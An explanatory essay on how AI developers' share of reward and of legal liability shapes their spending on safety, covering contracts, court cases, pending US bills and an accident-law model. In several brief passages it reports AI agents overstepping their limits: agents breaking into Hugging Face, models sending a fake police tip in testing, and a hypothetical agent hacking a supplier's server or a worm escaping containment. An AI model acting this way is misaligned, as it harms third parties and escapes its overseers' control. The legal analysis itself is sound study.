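# Credit, Blame and Care: How Splitting Reward from Liability for AI Outputs Affects Investment in Safety

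## What credit, blame and care mean

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system writes a report, answers a medical question or places an order, the result may earn someone money or harm someone. Law, contracts and public opinion determine who gets the credit and who takes the blame, and these may be different parties. A company may collect fees for everything its system writes while its customer is liable for the mistakes. Three bodies of work bear on whether such a split leads the company to spend less on safety. Economists of accident law study how the prospect of paying damages changes the precautions people take. Theorists of intellectual property study how the prospect of reward encourages people to invent and write. Philosophers ask who, if anyone, deserves praise or punishment for what a machine has done. "Credit" and "blame" mean something slightly different in each field, so their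 meanings are easy to confuse.

### One report, two outcomes

Suppose a consulting firm pays an AI developer $5,000 for a year's access to a language model (a system that writes text on request) and uses it for a single report. In one version, the report impresses a government department and wins the firm a $300,000 contract. In the other, the report wrongly accuses a named competitor of falsifying its accounts, and the competitor loses $300,000 of business. The model, the analyst who prompted it and the amount of checking are the same in both versions. The developer is the firm that built the model, the user is the consulting firm, and the competitor is a third party, meaning anyone else whom the result harms or helps.

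Both versions are plausible. Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a 237-page report to the federal government that cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The revised report disclosed the use of a generative AI system. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the NHS and other organisations said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

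Who gains and who pays depends a good deal on the agreement between developer and user. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement with business customers, fees are generally non-refundable, so the developer in the example keeps its $5,000 whether the report wins the contract or defames the competitor. The customer owns the output and is "solely responsible" for how it uses that output and for checking its accuracy.

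The money terms are more lopsided than that phrase suggests. If the consulting firm tried to recover its losses from the developer under the contract, a cap would limit the claim to what the firm had paid in the previous twelve months, here $5,000, unless it could show gross negligence or one of a few other exceptions. The firm promises to cover the developer against third parties' claims over the firm's content, and the cap does not apply to that promise. The competitor signed nothing and can still sue the developer directly, but the developer could then recover the cost from the firm. OpenAI, in turn, promises in its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, to cover business customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, with a list of exclusions. That promise would not help the consulting firm, because a defamation claim is not an intellectual property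 claim.

### Three kinds of credit and three kinds of blame

Credit can mean money, which both the developer and the consulting firm earn in the example. It can also mean legal ownership of the output, which only the firm gets. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* likewise leave ownership of outputs with the customer. OpenAI transfers its rights "if any", which is sensible because whether anyone holds copyright in such a text depends on current law. A developer can therefore earn a good income from outputs it doesn't own.

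Moral recognition is separate from payment and ownership, though authorship has traditionally combined them. According to Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, the status of author identifies where a work came from, allocates credit and blame for it, and is the basis for rights of ownership and recognition. AI can separate these functions. Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, hold that a person deserves credit for a good outcome only through some effort, talent or sacrifice. An analyst who typed two lines and pressed a button has contributed little of any of these. The firm still gets its $300,000 contract and owns the report, but perhaps no human deserves admiration for it, which philosophers call an achievement gap.

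Blame divides in a similar way, into a duty to compensate the victim, punishment, and moral blame. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, by Danaher, gives the example of a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian. The driver is morally at fault, has to pay compensation and goes to prison. One person ordinarily bears all three, so there is little reason to tell them apart. Danaher argues that they separate when a highly autonomous machine causes the harm. A strict liability rule or a public insurance fund can ensure that the victim is paid, but neither makes anyone deserve punishment. Danaher therefore distinguishes a liability gap, where nobody has to compensate the victim, from a retribution gap, where people want someone punished but nobody deserves it.

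In the example, the consulting firm owes the competitor compensation. Moral blame falls more naturally on the analyst who did not check the accusation, or on the manager who allowed no time for checking. Punishment might come from a client that removes the firm from its list of suppliers. Something similar happened after the Deloitte report. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee as compensation, but the refund went to the government, not to the law professor to whom the report had attributed a non-existent book. According to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), the Department of Finance also began reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved government supplier. Losing that status could cost the firm far more than the refund, but none of the lost income would go to anyone the report had wronged.

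People can also face moral blame without legal liability. Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* concerns four accounting scholars who apologised to the Australian Senate for a submission containing false allegations against large consulting firms. One of them had used Google's Bard chatbot for the research. The firms got an apology. The Senate had published the submission under parliamentary privilege, as *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* notes, and this privilege shields such statements from defamation suits.

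### Care, activity and the rules of liability

Care means costly steps that lower the chance or size of harm. A developer takes care when, for instance, it pays testers to find out how often its model invents accusations against real companies and then retrains the model to do so less often. Activity level means how much, how soon and how widely a system is released and used, as distinct from how carefully. A developer raises its activity level when it opens the same model to two million customers instead of the one million it had planned.

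Some invented figures show why the distinction matters. If a model produces one false accusation in every 10,000 reports, and customers write a million reports a year, we would expect 100 false accusations a year. Better testing that halves the error rate reduces this to 50, but if the developer then doubles its sales, the number returns to 100. The developer is now twice as careful per report and serves twice as many customers, but third parties suffer as much as before. A rule might improve care without affecting activity, or the reverse.

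An externality is a benefit or harm to others that the party who causes it is neither paid nor charged for. The competitor's $300,000 loss is an externality of the developer's business as long as the developer pays none of it. If other departments read the report and improve their own policies without paying, that benefit is also an externality, because neither the firm nor the developer receives any of its value. Internalising an externality means making the party that causes it bear the cost or receive the benefit.

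Liability for harm usually follows one of two legal standards, negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The developer would owe the competitor damages if it had released the model without testing it for invented accusations, but nothing if it had tested properly and missed one. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the developer would owe the same damages in both situations.

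van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that American courts already apply a form of strict liability to people who keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas. They also give an AI case that shows what turns on the choice. Researchers testing a powerful model prompt it to write a computer worm, the worm gets out of the test environment, and it damages property on millions of machines. In a negligence suit the victims would have to prove that the company's containment measures fell short of reasonable care. Strict liability would spare them that argument, although they would still have to trace the worm to the company.

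### Four pairings of reward and liability

For any one party, money gained and damages owed can combine in four ways. Suppose the report brings a total benefit of $100,000 after the costs of the work: $5,000 to the developer, $55,000 to the consulting firm and $40,000 to the department that reads it. A party's reward share, *r*, is the fraction of the total benefit it receives, so *r* is 0.05 for the developer and 0.55 for the firm. A party's liability share, *s*, is the fraction of the expected harm it pays for. If the firm would have to compensate the competitor for its whole loss, *s* is 1 for the firm and 0 for the developer.

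A mismatch between credit and blame is a difference between a party's own *r* and *s*. The developer and the firm both have one here, in opposite directions. If the firm had only $100,000, it could pay a third of the $300,000 loss, so its *s* would drop to one third and the competitor would bear the rest. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a large enough catastrophe would make even a big AI company judgment-proof.

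Google had both the reward and the liability in a case that a Munich court decided in May 2026 about its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that one summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. The court held Google directly liable because it regarded the summary as Google's own content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The liability was modest. Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* describes a temporary order to stop circulating the false claims and to pay 80 percent of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal.

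A year earlier, OpenAI had the reward without the liability. ChatGPT had generated a false statement for a user that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation, according to the law firm Benesch. Walters sued in Georgia and lost, so OpenAI kept its revenue and paid him no damages. The judge found no proof of negligence or of "actual malice" (knowing that a statement is false, or not caring), according to *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT’s Invented Allegations*. Other US courts may rule differently. In July 2026 Google failed to get a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck thrown out, as reported in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

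Liability without reward is common in single events, though few people accept it over a whole year. OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for whatever its AI agents do and post on their behalf. Someone whose agent posts a false accusation against a hotel while arranging a trip gains nothing from the accusation and may have to answer for it. The same user has presumably saved many hours on other trips. An analysis of incentives should cover all of these trips, because people choose their precautions before they know which event will happen. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes a moral version of this pairing, in which people who write with AI are "losing on both sides" because they carry the full responsibility and share the credit with the system.

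The AI system itself has neither reward nor liability, because it earns and owns nothing and no one can sue it, but people still blame it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases of harm involving generative AI and to divide the fault in percentages. About 36 percent of them gave the AI system a share in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the system was not a legal person and had them divide the fault again.

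One juror at first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the company that deployed the system, 35 percent to its user and 15 percent to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 percent to the company and 45 percent to the user. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, the victim would collect $75,000 for a $100,000 injury. If the company had taken on the AI's 15 percent and the other shares had stayed the same, the victim would have collected $90,000.

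This juror was an extreme case, but in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Much of that is arithmetic, because scaling the remaining percentages back up to 100 raises all of them. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift in 26 of 95 verdicts. The participants read short descriptions online and decided individually, without deliberating as a jury would. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that blame placed on an AI automatically passes to the company behind it.

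### The question

A mismatch between reward and liability could change how careful a developer is, how much it releases, or only who ends up richer, and the consulting example is compatible with each of these. A developer that pays none of the competitor's $300,000 might cut its testing budget. It might instead test as thoroughly as ever but sell the model earlier and to more customers than it would if it had to cover the losses. Or the consulting firm, knowing that it will have to pay for any false accusation, might offer $5,000 for a model that seldom invents them and only $2,000 for one that often does. The developer would then bear the cost of the harm through the price it receives, and moving the legal liability from one company to the other might change little except how much money each has.

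## Who is rewarded and who is liable under present law

A contract between a developer and a user binds only those two. The general law of ownership and liability determines whether a rival may copy the consulting firm's report and whether the competitor accused in the report can collect anything. As of December 2026, the ownership rules are fairly settled and matter little to a developer's income. The liability rules vary by country and by type of harm, and in the United States many of the most important ones are still bills.

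### Who owns an output

US copyright law requires a human author. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture made by a system he had built, the Creativity Machine, listing the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court and then the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, Thaler v. Perlmutter (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

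The appeals court held that the author must be a human, but can be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". A picture made with AI can therefore have an owner if somebody contributed enough to it. How much they must contribute is still unsettled. The Copyright Office said in a January 2025 report that prompts alone are generally not enough, although a person's own editing and arrangement can qualify. On that view, the consulting firm could register very little of what the analyst produced by typing two lines.

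US patent law also requires a human inventor. In November 2025 the Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier guidance and now treats an AI system as a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment. An inventor is a person who conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. If a chemist asks a model for a better battery electrolyte and gets back a formula that no one had thought of, the invention may have no inventor and therefore be unpatentable.

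The United Kingdom has a different rule, at least on paper. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a work that a computer generates without a human author belongs to whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. That could be the person typing the prompt or the company that built the system. In Nova v Mazooma (2006), a case about a pool video game, the judge treated the game's designer, not the player, as the author of the images on the screen. An AI developer might try the same argument, though a long and detailed prompt contributes much more than a player's shot. In a consultation opened in December 2024, the government said it favoured repealing the rule unless the responses showed that it was useful.

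Chinese courts have given some users copyright in AI outputs. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a portrait made with the image generator Stable Diffusion because the man who made it had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. He won 500 yuan, about $70, from a blogger who had reposted the picture. A court in Changshu reached a similar result in 2025. That same year, a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over pictures of children's chairs because the claimant could not show enough creative input. These are lower-court decisions, and other Chinese courts can disagree with them.

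### How the developer is paid anyway

A developer sells access, through a subscription or a price per unit of text, and the customer pays before anyone knows whether the output qualifies for copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore leave ownership of outputs to their customers without losing this revenue, though both restrict by contract the use of outputs to build competing models. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, has gone further and required companies with more than $1 million in yearly revenue to buy one of its more expensive plans to own their images, although US law may not recognise that ownership.

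Ownership can still affect the developer's income indirectly. Suppose a publisher expects to earn $50,000 from an illustrated book if it holds the copyright, but only $20,000 if anyone may reprint the pictures. It will pay less for the image generator if it can't hold the copyright. The consulting firm, however, wins its $300,000 contract if the client likes the advice, and copyright in the text adds almost nothing. The human-authorship rule therefore lowers the user's reward in some trades and leaves the developer's fees mostly intact.

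Thaler is an unusual case because he was both developer and user. For this one picture, he had no exclusive right to sell and no harm to pay for, which is about as close as a real developer comes to having neither reward nor liability. A commercial developer nearly always has the reward, so its pairing of reward and liability depends on whether it must also pay for harm.

### Liability for what a system writes

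Google had both the reward and the liability in the Munich case on its AI Overviews. It argued that users can check the summaries for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, but the court rejected these defences (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). If the court had accepted them, the publisher that the summary falsely accused would have borne the harm, though it had no chance to check the summary before strangers read it.

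Schneier, a security technologist, thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds. He multiplies an error rate of about 10 percent by 5 trillion searches a year and gets 16,000 wrong summaries a second. This is too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. If only a fifth did, there would still be 3,200 errors a second, and if one in a million of those defamed somebody, Google would face about 276 new victims a day. One of the people already suing is Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who filed in Ontario after a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

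In another Munich case, brought by the music rights society GEMA, a regional court held OpenAI responsible in November 2025 for ChatGPT's reproduction of German song lyrics. The court did not accept that the users who typed simple prompts were to blame. Here too the developer had both the reward and the liability, although it could appeal.

A Guangzhou court reached a comparable result in February 2024 over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A company's website let paying members generate pictures, some of which closely resembled the character. The Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the company to stop producing them and to pay the Chinese licensee 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The court faulted the company for offering no channel for complaints, no warning to users and no labels on the pictures, so the damages depended partly on a lack of care. The court refused to order changes to the training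 data because the company had not trained the model but bought access to it from another firm. The company that ran the website therefore received revenue and bore liability, while the firm that built the model earned its fee and was not a defendant.

The same thing can happen whenever a company uses a developer's chatbot to deal with the public. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. Air Canada was the chatbot's user in that dispute. If an outside developer supplied the chatbot, that developer kept its fee and owed the passenger nothing.

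Schneier approves of holding Air Canada to its chatbot's promise, and would extend the principle by treating any AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. He worries that companies would otherwise replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with software partly to escape liability for mistakes. This is a good reason to hold Air Canada liable, but a weaker reason to exempt the developer. A developer that isn't liable for what its customers do with the model has less reason to reduce errors, unless those customers make it do so.

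In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 might bar such a suit before a court considers whether the developer took care. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", which is why Facebook is not ordinarily liable for a user's defamatory post. A developer could argue that its model only rearranges facts from other people's web pages at a user's request. But the model composes the sentence, which is why Schneier compares an AI summary to a newspaper article. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI's existential legal crisis*, also expect the defence to fail, because Section 230 covers what users post and not what a platform itself creates. Their reading seems better, particularly when an accusation appears on no web page. The question remains unsettled, and OpenAI won Mark Walters's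 defamation suit on other grounds.

If courts did apply Section 230, careless and careful developers alike would be rewarded for a large class of outputs without being liable for them. Congress could settle the question by repealing Section 230. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would do so two years after enactment and put a duty of care on both developers and users, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026, reprinted by Mondaq).

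### Injuries and defective products

Families who say a chatbot contributed to a death have had more success by treating the chatbot as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes Garcia v. Character.AI, in which a mother sued a chatbot's developer after her son's suicide. The court let the claim proceed because it concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas the chatbot expressed. The court did not decide whether the company was liable, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

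State governments have since sued too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the eight allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". California sued on 16 November over OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's argument that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

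A suit by a state can raise a developer's costs without compensating anyone who was hurt, because civil penalties generally go to the government. This matters a great deal to the victims, but it may not affect the developer's incentives. A company that expects to lose $10 million has the same reason to prevent the harm whether it pays the money to victims or to California.

Product liability may harm safety by discouraging AI companies from speaking openly about risks. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour because, they say, such cases depend on whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the company knew of it, and AI companies have warned about their own products more loudly than any other industry. The companies will presumably argue that frequent warnings show how seriously they took the danger. If juries disagree, developers may come to see honest public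 risk assessments as legally risky, even though the rule is meant to make them more careful.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the maker was careless. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal role, a court may presume either point. A maker cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim, and a developer whose defective model goes into someone else's product can be liable alongside that product's maker.

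The directive protects individuals only against death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. The competitor in the consulting example is a company that lost business, so it would get nothing. The directive may not cover some injuries either, because its preamble says that information as such is not a product. Lawyers could dispute whether a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer is bad information or a software malfunction. The maker also has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a volunteer developer has neither reward nor liability.

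The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more of these cases by making it easier to prove that a careless party's AI system had caused a loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims for defamation or lost business, as it did in the Munich case on AI Overviews.

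Elsewhere, developers are by default liable only if they are at fault. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods but probably does not cover software supplied on its own. In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim over a chatbot's false answer about a university, in a decision reported in January 2026. The court treated the chatbot as a service subject to ordinary fault rules, not as a product subject to strict liability. Under such rules, a developer that takes reasonable care keeps the reward but is not liable for the harm that still occurs.

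### Agents that break the law

The largest uncertainty in US law concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays when an agent causes damage, or how careful a company must be. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also finds no clear answer in existing law. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, so prosecutors have no obvious defendant if neither the developer nor the user intended the break-in. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, expects that an agent could do what a person would be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

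Weil was speaking of existing law, where the clearest gap is in criminal law. Victims may still be able to sue for negligence. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices could already be used, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, so he evidently thought existing law was not enough.

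OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during the company's own testing. Neither case involved a customer whom the developer could blame. Disputes are harder to resolve when a retailer or an airline deploys an agent that a developer trained, because both companies influenced what the agent did.

The Trump administration would rather rely on liability than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". In October, an administration task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the consequences if they did not. Shortly before, AI executives had signed a statement of safety values at the White House. The president called it "morally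 binding", but a hospital with a damaged computer system could not sue under it. For liability to replace regulation, someone has to establish who is liable, and several bills try to settle this.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the start of October (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the hacking statute, and 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out its terms. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. A user would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

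Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is stricter towards developers. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of it on 7 October. It is a discussion draft, not yet a bill before the House. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

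An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, covers AI systems generally. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would class them as products and let people sue in federal court when one causes harm. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn and strict liability (The National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). Users could be liable for misusing or modifying a system without authorisation, but could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent. The bill's text also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which is relevant to contracts like the one that capped the consulting firm's claim at $5,000.

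These proposals would lead to very different results in a hypothetical case where a retailer uses an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server and does $2 million of damage. The developer had installed sensible safeguards, and the retailer had no reason to expect trouble. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, neither company appears to be liable, so the supplier bears the loss and the developer has reward without liability. Under Trahan's draft, the developer pays the $2 million. Under the AI LEAD Act, liability would depend on whether the supplier could show that the agent was defective or that strict liability applied. If the developer had skipped the safeguards, all three would probably make it pay at least part of the damages.

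Senate leaders have been negotiating a different measure, a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that the draft would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block a release, subject to a challenge in court. This reporting does not establish whether an injured person could sue for breach of the duty. Without that right, the duty might change how carefully developers work but leave victims to bear their own losses. Agreement still seemed some way off in October, when the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

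The Senate draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks. A House discussion draft would override state laws on how companies develop models but preserve common-law remedies, according to Hujber, so negligence claims would presumably survive. These limits matter because states are moving faster than Congress. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would subject chatbots to product liability claims and impose strict liability on their providers. EPIC, a privacy group that helped write the model for the bill, reports in *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* that a committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee.

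None of these US proposals is law, and most would do little to help the competitor in the consulting example. They concern hacking, catastrophic risks or injuries to chatbot users, and American product liability does not normally cover purely financial losses. A company that loses $300,000 of business to a false accusation would still have to sue for defamation.

| Jurisdiction or proposal | Who owns the output | Who pays for harm | Pairing for the developer |
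|---|---|---|---|
| United States, present law | The human author if there is one; otherwise nobody | A party at fault, or the maker of a defective product; Section 230 may block some claims | Often reward without liability; both if product claims or state suits succeed |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | No change | Developer without reasonable safeguards; reckless user | Both if safeguards are missing; otherwise reward without liability |
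| CLAIM Act draft | No change | Developer, careful or not | Reward with liability |
| AI LEAD Act | No change | Developer for defects; user for misuse or modification | Reward with liability for defects |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | No change | Not settled | Depends on whether victims can sue |
| New Jersey A5607 | No change | Chatbot provider | Reward with liability if the developer is the provider |
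| European Union | A human author, if there is one | Maker of a defective product, for injury, private property and private data | Reward with liability for those harms; neither for non-commercial open source |
| Germany | A human author, if there is one | Google for its AI Overviews; OpenAI for song lyrics | Reward with liability |
| United Kingdom | Whoever made the necessary arrangements; repeal proposed | Usually a party at fault | Reward without liability if careful |
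| China | The user, given enough creative input | A service provider at fault | Reward with liability if at fault; otherwise reward without liability |

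## How liability changes the care a developer takes

A developer that has to pay for the harm its model does has a reason to test the model first. Economists of accident law use a short calculation to show how much testing is worth doing, and how much less a developer will do if it expects to pay for only part of the harm. Brown first proved the main results in 1973, according to *Liability for Accidents* (2008), an entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics.

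### The accident model

Let *x* be the amount a developer spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance that its system causes an accident, and *H* the size of the harm in dollars. More care lowers the chance of harm, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of the care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*.

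At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm, or −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1. A developer that spends less misses precautions that would prevent more expected harm than they cost, while any spending beyond that level costs more than the harm it prevents.

A developer with liability share *s* minimises something else:

*x* + *s*·*p*(*x*)*H*.

The developer pays for all of the care but saves only a fraction *s* of the harm that the care prevents, so it stops spending on care when −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1/*s*. With *s* at 0.5, it stops while another dollar of care would still prevent almost two dollars of harm. With *s* at zero, it spends nothing. *The Economics of Tort Law* (Dari Mattiacci and Parisi, 2003) describes this as an externality of precaution, because without liability the developer pays for care that benefits strangers.

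The reward enters when we write out the developer's profit. If *B* is the total benefit of the system, before subtracting care and harm, the profit is

*rB* − *x* − *s*·*p*(*x*)*H*.

As long as *B* does not depend on care, *rB* is the same at every level of care. Adding the same amount to every option does not change which one is best, so *r* does not affect how much care the developer takes. A developer that earns ten times as much from the same system would test it the same amount. The level of care depends instead on *s*. Both *r* and liability affect whether the developer releases the system, because it does so only if the profit is positive, and expected damages reduce profit.

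That conclusion holds only if its assumption about *B* does. A safeguard that makes a model refuse ordinary requests lowers the benefit, and care can also depend on the reward when developers have limited assets or are racing each other.

### A worked example

Suppose a failure would cost third parties $100 million and the system's total benefit is $9 million. The developer can choose among three levels of care.

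| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10m | −$1m |
| Moderate | $2m | 4% | $4m | $3m |
| High | $5m | 2% | $2m | $2m |

Moderate care is best. The first $2 million prevents $6 million of expected harm, while the next $3 million prevents only $2 million more.

If the developer's liability share is *s*, taking no care costs it 10*s* million dollars and moderate care costs it 2 + 4*s* million. The developer therefore takes moderate care only if *s* is above one third. At a share of 0.3, it would pay $3 million without care and $3.2 million with it, so it saves $200,000 by skipping tests that would have spared other people $6 million.

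Too much liability also distorts the choice of care. The developer would choose high care if *s* exceeded 1.5, which might happen if juries regularly added large punitive damages to compensation. The extra care would then cost more than the harm it prevented.

Combining reward and liability shares gives the following results.

| *r* | *s* | What the developer does | Its profit | Result for society |
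|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Releases with moderate care | $3m | $3m gain |
| 1 | 0.3 | Releases without care | $6m | $1m loss |
| 0.5 | 1 | Does not release | $0 | No gain or loss |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Releases with moderate care | $0.5m | $3m gain |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Does not release | $0 | No gain or loss |

For a developer with full reward, cutting the liability share from 1 to 0.3 doubles its profit and turns a $3 million gain for society into a $1 million loss. Nearly all of the extra profit comes from paying for less of the harm, and skipping the tests adds only $200,000. The developer with half the reward and full liability would take care if it released the system, but it would lose $1.5 million. If its liability is halved, it releases the system and still takes care, because its share of 0.5 is above the one-third threshold for doing so.

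Matching *r* and *s* therefore helped in one case but failed when both were 0.3. The developer pays for all of the care, whatever its shares of the benefit and the harm, so in this example a careful release is profitable only if the matched shares exceed 0.4.

Matching the two shares does prevent a developer from profiting from a release that does more harm than good, which is possible only if its *r* is larger than its *s*. If the two are equal, the developer receives a fraction of the benefit minus the harm and pays the whole cost of care. When the full difference would not cover that cost, a fraction of it won't either. But a matched developer can still be careless with a useful system. If the total benefit were $12 million and both shares were 0.3, the developer would make $600,000 without care and $400,000 with it. Society would gain $2 million from the careless release, compared with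 $6 million from a careful one.

### What negligence changes

So far the developer has paid its share of any harm, whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic definition of negligence in a 1947 American case, United States v. Carroll Towing. Under his definition, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss.

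Courts have to apply this test to each further step of care, as Dari Mattiacci and Parisi point out. Moderate care costs $2 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm, so a developer who omits it is negligent. High care would cost another $3 million and prevent only $2 million more, so stopping at moderate care is not negligent. A court that compared the total cost of high care, $5 million, with the $8 million of expected harm it prevents would wrongly require high care.

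Under a negligence rule with moderate care as the standard, the developer with half the reward and full liability spends $2 million on care and owes no damages for the harm that care doesn't prevent. It earns $4.5 million, so it releases the system carefully and makes a profit of $2.5 million. Without care, it would owe $10 million in expected damages.

Under negligence, the developer takes care in every row of the table. Even with a liability share of 0.3, a careless developer expects to pay $3 million, while a careful one pays $2 million. The minimum liability share needed for the developer to take care falls from one third to one fifth.

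The victims do less well, because third parties still face $4 million of expected harm without compensation. In the half-reward case, people other than the developer also get $4.5 million of benefits, but those people may not be the ones facing the harm. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, sets aside such questions of distribution and the cost of running the courts to focus on incentives.

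Negligence also requires courts to know a good deal about *p*(*x*), because the judge must estimate how much each test would have lowered the risk. Under strict liability, the judge only has to measure the harm, and the developer works out the best precautions. According to *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, even small, symmetric errors in applying Hand's test substantially distort care.

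This problem is hard to see in the example because the steps between levels of care are so large. A developer at moderate care would move to high care only if it expected courts to find moderate care negligent more than 75 percent of the time. The problem arises more easily with smaller steps. If $50,000 of extra paperwork lowered the chance of a mistaken verdict by two percentage points, it would save the developer $80,000 in expected damages without making anyone safer.

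### Careful, but too much of it

Now suppose the system's total benefit is only $5 million and the developer receives all of it. Even with moderate care, the system costs society $6 million, so nobody should release it. A strictly liable developer would lose $1 million by releasing it, and so would not. Under negligence, the developer pays only the $2 million for care, keeps $3 million and releases the system.

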